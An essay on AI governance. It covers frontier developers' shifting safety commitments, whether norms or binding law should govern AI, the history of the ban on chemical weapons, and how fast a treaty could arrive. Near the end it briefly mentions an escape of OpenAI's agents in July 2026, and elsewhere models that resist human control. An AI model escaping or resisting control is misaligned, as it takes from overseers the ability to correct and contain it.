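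xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report drew a sharper reaction. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called xAI's conduct irresponsible and a breach of industry practice, and xAI published a report the following month. Nobody has shown that the criticism caused xAI to publish, but it suggests that the norm had some force among people who build these systems.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This promise was separate from the later Seoul commitments. In February 2025, Google replaced its list of forbidden uses with a promise to weigh benefits against risks and to respect international law and human rights.

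James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. The point about competition is partly an argument that restraint would be a disadvantage. But their main reason, supporting national security, would apply even without close rivals, because it implies that a company like Google should not rule out military work in the first place.

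Other companies had already relaxed their limits on military use. OpenAI removed its general ban in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. Human rights groups criticised Google, but no other leading developer penalised it. This resembles the process Panke and Petersohn describe, in which violations go unpunished until the new practice seems normal.

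A narrower limit on military AI has held up under greater pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon but said it kept similar limits. OpenAI still felt a need to show that it agreed with the principle, even though the government had penalized Anthropic for its position.

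#### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 change fits neither kind of dispute. The company accepted that dangerous models need strong safeguards and that its own models could be dangerous. It said only that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

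Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its 2023 promise to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it no longer made sense to commit to this alone while competitors raced ahead. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. It kept the possibility of a delay if Anthropic was leading the race and considered the danger of catastrophe significant. The new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul, which did not depend on what anyone else did.

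Both companies were in effect describing an assurance game. Their reasoning weakens a norm's validity less than Google's argument about weapons does, and it still allows for a common rule. But it can undo restraint just as quickly. Suppose three companies each test new models for eight weeks, and each reserves the right to test only a week longer than its least careful rival. If one cuts its testing to two weeks, the others can cut theirs to three without breaking any promise.

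A company may complain that it can't show restraint alone because it wants its rivals to show restraint too, or because it wants an excuse. Its response to a proposed law that would bind them all is better evidence of which it wants. If it opposes every such law, the complaint is hard to believe.

Practice has sometimes also become stricter. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. But shortly before that, it had narrowed the range of insiders its security had to guard against. In July OpenAI took similar precautions over biological weapons with its ChatGPT agent, and in September Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that could manipulate people or resist human control.

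In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next training run, nine months after it had given up its promise to pause. It was therefore acting more cautiously, at least for six weeks, even though its written commitment was weaker than before.

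## Whether AI governance needs law, norms or both

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training partly because its rivals had made no such promise. A law binding every leading developer would have removed that reason. For companies that prefer to be careful when their rivals are too, such a law would work mainly by changing what they expect their rivals to do.

### How law and norms affect each other

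Most leading developers accept that they should test frontier models before releasing them, but each decides for itself which models count as frontier models. A law could define the term and name someone to rule on doubtful cases. It could also create a body to revisit the subject regularly, as the Committee against Torture does when it reviews each member's record. A company that broke the law would face fines and lawsuits as well as criticism.

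Norms help enforce law where inspectors can't reach. Suppose a government uses 200 engineers to train a model secretly above a treaty's limit. If each engineer has an independent 1% chance of reporting the work because they think it's wrong, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If they all see the limit as a bureaucratic nuisance, the secret may last for years. A government can choose loyal staff, but that is harder if most people with the right skills believe in the limit.

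A penalty can also weaken a norm. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six introduced a small fine, and lateness there roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt that they were paying for a service. California's law on frontier AI caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue could similarly treat as a fee for breaking the law.

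A weak treaty can also satisfy public demand for action without doing much about the problem. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a broad treaty on AI but warn that it could create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. Voluntary promises carry a similar danger, because a company that has signed a pledge can tell legislators that the problem is already being dealt with. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

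### Chemical weapons, with and without inspectors

The ban on chemical weapons is a useful case because the norm and the law developed at different times. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned shells whose purpose was to spread poison gas. This was easy to agree on because no army yet relied on such a weapon (American Legion, 2013). In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War.

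The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let states make and store it. It provided for no inspectors or penalties, and many governments reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first. Italy and Japan later used gas against opponents that could not retaliate with it. Italy had ratified the Protocol when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which used gas in China, had signed the Protocol but not ratified it.

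#### Restraint in the Second World War

The major powers had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but the armies fighting in Europe did not use it on the battlefield. (Nazi Germany murdered enormous numbers of prisoners with gas in its camps.) Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, report that historians mostly agree on three reasons for this restraint in battle: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and armies were not ready to use it.

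Price and Tannenwald argue that the norm also lay behind the other two reasons. Armies were unprepared partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain why governments held back from gas in particular, since they bombed cities and sank merchant ships despite the same risk. The legal limits on submarine warfare collapsed in the same war in which the ban on gas mostly held.

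The American war against Japan is the best test, because Japan posed no serious threat of retaliation with gas, and gas would have been effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels. The United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975, so the treaty did not bind it during the war, but the United States still did not use gas.

But the norm against chemical weapons might not have held much longer. In 1945 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using them against the Japanese. Dolan (2013) argues in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that a taboo can weaken when it conflicts with another norm. A commander who also feels a duty to save his own soldiers may see breaking the taboo as the lesser wrong. The war ended before an invasion of Japan could test this.

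#### Iraq's attacks

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran between 1983 and 1988, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. UN experts confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian troops. The Security Council condemned the attacks but imposed no sanctions, and the United States, which did not want Iran to win, gave Iraq military intelligence. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed up to 5,000 people.

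Iraq denied the attacks for years, which suggests that it expected disapproval. But the disapproval had almost no consequences, and other governments in the region could see that chemical weapons had helped Iraq. The Protocol also fit Halabja poorly, because its drafters wrote it for wars between states, and Iraq was attacking its own citizens.

#### The 1993 convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, closed many of these gaps. It bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, under any circumstances. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch from a new body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also inspects civilian chemical plants.

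The convention also settled an old dispute about tear gas. The United States had used it widely in Vietnam and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

On 7 July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of its chemical munitions at a plant in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of all the world's declared stockpiles, which totalled 72,304 tonnes. The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members by then, and four countries were not members.

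The convention was only partly responsible for this. Congress had ordered the destruction of much of the American stockpile in 1985, and the end of the Cold War made the weapons less useful to both superpowers. The United States also finished destroying its stockpile 11 years after the latest deadline the convention allowed. But a government that intends to disarm still needs to convince its rivals that it has done so, and the old norm gave nobody the right to inspect its weapons sites.

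#### Syria

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces fired sarin into the Damascus suburb of Ghouta on 21 August 2013, killing more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, helped arrange a deal under which Syria joined within eight weeks. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries had removed all of them by the middle of 2014.

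Syria had not declared everything, and its forces went on using chlorine and sarin. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 killed more than 80 people. The United States responded with a missile strike on a Syrian airbase, and it launched missiles again with Britain and France after another attack in 2018. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the mandate of the investigators who were naming the culprits. The convention's members then voted to let the OPCW name the culprits itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

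The Assad regime fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that OPCW members restored Syria's vote in July 2026. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old regime had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia still disputes the findings against Assad.

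The norm against chemical weapons restrained many armies, including some that no treaty bound. The Chemical Weapons Convention got rid of most of the weapons, which the norm had not done in seventy years, and gave investigators a standing right to inspect what was left. Neither stopped Syria's government from using chemical weapons when it was fighting for survival and had a protector on the Security Council. Disarmament there began only after a threat of force and did not get much further until a revolution.

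Britain thinks the norm against chemical weapons is now in more danger than at any time since governments signed the convention. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026, it accused Russia of poisoning people with nerve agents and of using tear gas and similar agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. It also cited allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan. Because the convention already settled whether the ban covers tear gas in war, the argument about Ukraine can be about what Russia did.

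For AI, the most troubling part of this history is that inspectors needed more than a decade to find the 42 bombs. The world could survive that delay, but it might not survive a similar one in finding a secret superintelligence project.

### Does breaking the law make an act less popular?

If voters object to illegal acts, a treaty can restrain a democratic government even when no other country punishes violations. Researchers test whether voters object by describing a policy to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one group that the policy breaks international law.

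Experiments on whether information about the law changes Americans' support for torture have had mixed results. Political scientist Geoffrey Wallace reported in 2013 that information about treaty commitments reduced support. In a similar 2016 study by Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, a bare majority of the control group supported torture, and telling participants that it violated international law or the US Constitution made no statistically significant difference.

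These two findings may be less contradictory than they look, because the effects are probably small and hard to detect. If opinion is evenly split, chance can produce a gap of six percentage points between two groups of 500 people, so an experiment of that size could miss a real effect of four or five points. Such an effect would matter in a close vote in Congress but would not stop a determined president.

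Saki Kuzushima, Kenneth Mori McElwain and Yuki Shiraito ran an experiment in Japan to compare how legal obligations and common international practice affect public opinion. They asked about whaling, the death penalty, hate speech and the rule that married couples must share a surname. Some respondents read that Japan's policy conflicted with its legal obligations, and others read that it differed from what most countries do. The legal argument changed opinions more. This suggests that a treaty can influence public opinion more than a norm alone, at least among people who already care about their country's legal commitments.

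AI governance should not rely too heavily on public opinion to make governments comply. Voters can object only to violations they know about, and a government that broke a limit on AI training would probably do so in secret. Public opinion also restrains the American government much more directly than the Chinese one.

### Binding limits as the only adequate answer

One camp holds that only binding limits will do, because a single defector could cause irreversible harm. Suppose that ten developers follow a norm against some dangerous kind of training, and that each has a 95% chance of keeping to it in any year. That is impressive compliance by most standards, but the chance that all ten keep to it for five years is only about 8%. If a law with inspections raised each developer's annual figure to 99.5%, the chance would be about 78%. (This treats the developers as independent. In practice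 one breach would probably lead to others.)

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) develops this position in detail. It argues for a "pause button" that could stop any training run above a set amount of computation. The button would need clear rules so that inspectors have something to measure against, enforcement so that developers don't ignore the rules, and verification so that they don't secretly evade them.

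They compare enforcing AI rules to collecting income tax. Employers withhold tax before they pay wages, so most people never get the chance to cheat, and auditors look for any remaining cheating afterwards. Chip licences and caps built into the hardware would likewise limit the opportunity to break the rules. Putting prevention first suits irreversible harms, because a fine or a prison sentence after a catastrophe would come too late to help anyone.

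However, President Trump has rejected any international scheme to govern AI. If only a binding treaty is adequate, and the country with the leading laboratories won't sign one, the argument seems to imply that governance should wait.

Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. In a *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) issued in September 2026, he urged every country to act at home by licensing AI systems before companies develop or release them, making executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halting work on the most dangerous capabilities. He also called on them to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

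This would give Europe or India some influence over American companies, which want customers there, but it would work better for products than for research. A laboratory that used an unreleased model to build its successor would have nothing on sale for a foreign government to ban. National law can cover much of the danger without a treaty, but it is least effective against the part this camp fears most.

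### Soft law and existing institutions

Others would rely on standards, codes and existing bodies. A committee of experts can agree on a testing method in months and revise it when models change, while a treaty amendment may need the consent of dozens of parliaments. Companies can also take part directly. If several bodies try different approaches, they can learn from one another's mistakes.

Much of the necessary law may exist already. Chesterman thinks human rights law and product liability can deal with bias and unsafe products, so long as courts apply them to AI. He also reports that when governments discussed global AI governance at the UN in 2024, they had no interest in creating ambitious new institutions or in funding them.

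But governments can also easily loosen rules that are easy to tighten. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England, was about AI safety, and governments on several continents went on to found safety institutes. By 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and that year's summit, in Paris, was about "AI action". Many who went described it as closer to a trade show. Governments could make these changes without breaking a rule or giving notice of withdrawal.

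Soft law also covers few countries. In 2024 the United Nations looked at the seven most important international AI initiatives and found that only the members of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, belonged to all of them. About a hundred states belonged to none.

Defenders of soft law can reply that it often becomes binding. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul in 2024 are now a legal requirement for large developers in California. On this view, people learn which rules work during the voluntary stage, and legislators then copy the good ones. That seems to me the best argument for relying on soft law, but it implies that legislation is eventually necessary. It also holds only while the harm from mistakes remains tolerable.

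### A framework convention first

Villalobos and Maas propose a middle option, a framework convention, which is a treaty that works in two steps. States first agree on general duties and create a permanent conference of members, then negotiate protocols, which are further treaties that fill in the details. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is called a framework convention, but Villalobos and Maas want a separate one that any state could join from the start, without the Council of Europe treaty's exemptions for defence and research.

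Their case is partly political. Without a common treaty, the United States and its allies might write one set of rules, mostly about model safety and not too restrictive for their own companies. China might lead a rival group of poorer countries that cared more about sharing the benefits. A broad first agreement could keep both groups in one forum by including something each wants. It would also postpone the detailed rules until people knew more. Regulators of new technology face the Collingridge dilemma, in which they don't know what to regulate early on, and by the time they do, change has become difficult.

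The waiting is the weakness. Villalobos and Maas themselves give the dates at which well-known conventions and their protocols took effect:

| Framework convention | In force | Protocol or later agreement | In force | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone layer | 1988 | Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 4 months |
| Climate change | 1994 | Kyoto Protocol | 2005 | 11 years |
| | | Paris Agreement | 2016 | 22 years |
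| Biological diversity | 1993 | Cartagena Protocol | 2003 | 10 years |
| | | Nagoya Protocol | 2014 | 21 years |

They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention when they are already deadlocked, so the protocols are bound to be difficult. Some states may join the vague parent treaty and then refuse the protocols. Others may treat the treaty's minimum duties as all that anyone can ask of them.

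Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention. Where states already agree, perhaps on certain red lines, the convention itself would set specific duties and some means of checking compliance. The rest would go into protocols, which the convention would list and could set deadlines for negotiating. Members that complied would get access to markets or to some of the benefits of AI. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste similarly put detailed rules on transport in the main treaty and left liability for later.

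The hybrid is clearly better than an empty framework, but it requires states to agree early on something important. They agree most readily on principles such as human control and least readily on limits on their own laboratories. Setting deadlines for the remaining protocols may not help much, as the recent pandemic agreement suggests.

### The case against binding rules now

Critics of early treaties worry that negotiators will fix the wrong rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as an initial ceiling on training, but as training gets more efficient, developers could build equally capable models with less computation, and the ceiling would no longer stop dangerous ones. States rarely manage to amend large treaties, so an outdated ceiling could remain in force for decades.

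The other worry is that binding rules could concentrate power. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe hardware that would let someone shut down large clusters of chips remotely. Whoever controlled it could use it against a rival company or an unfriendly country. Licensing might also protect the largest developers, which can afford lawyers and auditors, from smaller competitors. The MIRI draft treaty would give two governments vetoes over the rules for everybody else.

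The first worry has a fairly good technical answer. A treaty can set the aim and let a smaller body update the numbers, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the ceiling on computation whenever a new model matches an older one on a broad set of tests while using less computation. But the updating body would need some discretion, which makes the second worry worse.

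Supporters of binding rules reply that power won't stay dispersed if AI is left unregulated. Chesterman points out that a few companies already decide what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards. If one company or government won the race to superintelligence, it might hold more power than any inspector. Critics can still say that competing companies check each other to some extent, and that a world regulator would have no competitor to check it.

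Which danger is greater depends on how likely a decisive winner is, and nobody knows that. But a treaty's design can reduce the danger from the regulator. The treaty could require several governments to approve any shutdown, make the regulator publish the reasons for each decision, let an independent tribunal hear appeals, and expire unless members renewed it. Each of these safeguards would also slow the response to a real violation. That delay could be reasonable before lowering a ceiling, but stopping a forbidden training run should take much less time.

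### Whether a treaty could arrive in time

In 2021, while COVID-19 was still killing people, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a treaty on pandemics. They adopted one on 20 May 2025. The day before, 124 countries had voted for it, 11 had abstained and none had voted against it, according to IISD's *WHO member states adopt pandemic agreement*.

Countries agreed on the pandemic treaty by postponing the hardest part. Poorer countries want a guarantee that if they share samples and data on a new disease, they will receive the vaccines that result. Richer countries want scientists to get the data quickly and with few conditions. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that an eighth round of talks on this in September 2026 made little progress.

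Negotiators had planned to finish this annex by May 2026 (Deol, Hannon and colleagues, *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, 2025). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries can't ratify the agreement until they have settled the annex (Deutschlandfunk, *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026), and 60 of them must then ratify it for it to take effect. The WHO's tobacco convention, which needed 40 ratifications, took effect 21 months after its adoption. At that pace, counting from May 2027, the pandemic agreement would take effect in early 2029, more than seven years after the decision to negotiate it.

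Even then it would be weak. Deol and colleagues note that negotiators removed the word "compliance" from the text and settled for "monitoring implementation". So far members have promised only to report periodically on themselves.

Rules for AI may be needed in less than seven years. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. These forecasts could be wrong by years, but if they are roughly right, an AI treaty that started now and moved at the pace of the pandemic agreement would arrive well after the period it was meant to govern.

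The pandemic talks are a poor guide to the fastest possible pace, though, because they involved nearly every country and a quarrel about who pays. Governments have sometimes moved much more quickly:

| Agreement | Time taken | What made it quick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American and Soviet cuts in short-range nuclear weapons (1991) | 8 days between the two announcements | Parallel promises, with no treaty or inspections |
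| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Under two weeks of final talks | Years of earlier talks, and no limit on underground tests, which were harder to verify |
| Syria joins the Chemical Weapons Convention (2013) | Under 8 weeks after the Ghouta attack | A threat of force, and a treaty that already existed |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents (1986) | 5 months from the Chernobyl disaster to adoption | A recent shock and a narrow duty |
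| Mine ban convention (1997) | 14 months from Canada's challenge to signature | Major powers that objected stayed out |

Several of these agreements were quick because they left out inspections or the countries that would have objected to them. Syria is the exception, and it was quick because the inspectors, rules and laboratories had already existed for sixteen years. Governments that want to move fast on AI in an emergency would therefore benefit from preparing what takes longest beforehand, including the equipment for checking data centres and a draft text that lawyers on both sides have already read.

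Chesterman argues that major international institutions have come only after a crisis, as the United Nations did after the Second World War. An AI crisis might be a bad time to start building one, since some of the feared harms are irreversible. Smaller accidents could create some of the same pressure to act. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 led the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to appear before the Security Council two months later, where they asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

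A staged approach could start with a duty to report serious accidents, modelled on the notification convention adopted after the Chernobyl accident. The United States and China could then declare their largest training runs to each other and let inspectors practise at one data centre in each country. A limit on training would come last, once both sides knew whether the inspections worked. States can also apply a treaty provisionally before ratifying it, as governments did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

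If the early stages go well, governments may also feel less pressure to reach the last one, much as a weak treaty can satisfy the demand for a strong one. Agreeing at the outset on what would trigger the next stage might help, though experience with the pandemic annex suggests that setting dates won't be enough.

### Which problems need which instruments

The four positions are partly about different problems, so a government can take different positions on different problems. A rule needs checks and penalties more when an actor could gain a lot by breaking it and others could do little about it afterwards.

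| Problem | Reason to break the rule | What it probably needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common formats for safety tests and accident reports | Very little, once most others use them | A shared standard |
| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Little, unless leaders fear losing their weapons in a first strike | A public pledge, built into military training |
| Biased or faulty AI products | Lower costs | Existing national law, applied to AI |
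| Honest reporting of accidents | Embarrassment and lawsuits | A legal duty, and protection for staff who report |
| Independent testing before release | Delay while rivals launch | National laws with penalties, and similar rules in other countries |
| Keeping models from helping to make biological weapons | Safeguards cost money, and most of the harm falls on others | National laws with inspections, and an agreed international minimum |
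| Training above an agreed danger limit, or letting AI improve itself without control | A possibly decisive lead | A binding agreement among all capable states, with fast verification and penalties |

The nuclear pledge is the most debatable entry. Breaking it could be catastrophic, which would normally call for inspections. But no government is likely to let a rival inspect its nuclear command system, and each has its own strong reason not to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A norm may be the best available instrument, though not a very secure one.

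A treaty would still depend on norms to address the last problem in the table. Inspectors can't easily check research, so researchers would have to be willing to refuse forbidden work or report it. Most of them would need to believe in the limit before a government asked them to break it.

A coordination game can also become closer to a prisoner's dilemma as the stakes rise. Laboratories might willingly share a testing standard while the results only inform customers, but once a bad result can stop a release, each laboratory has a reason to prefer an easy test. It would be safer to put independent people in charge of the standard while the laboratories still have little reason to object.
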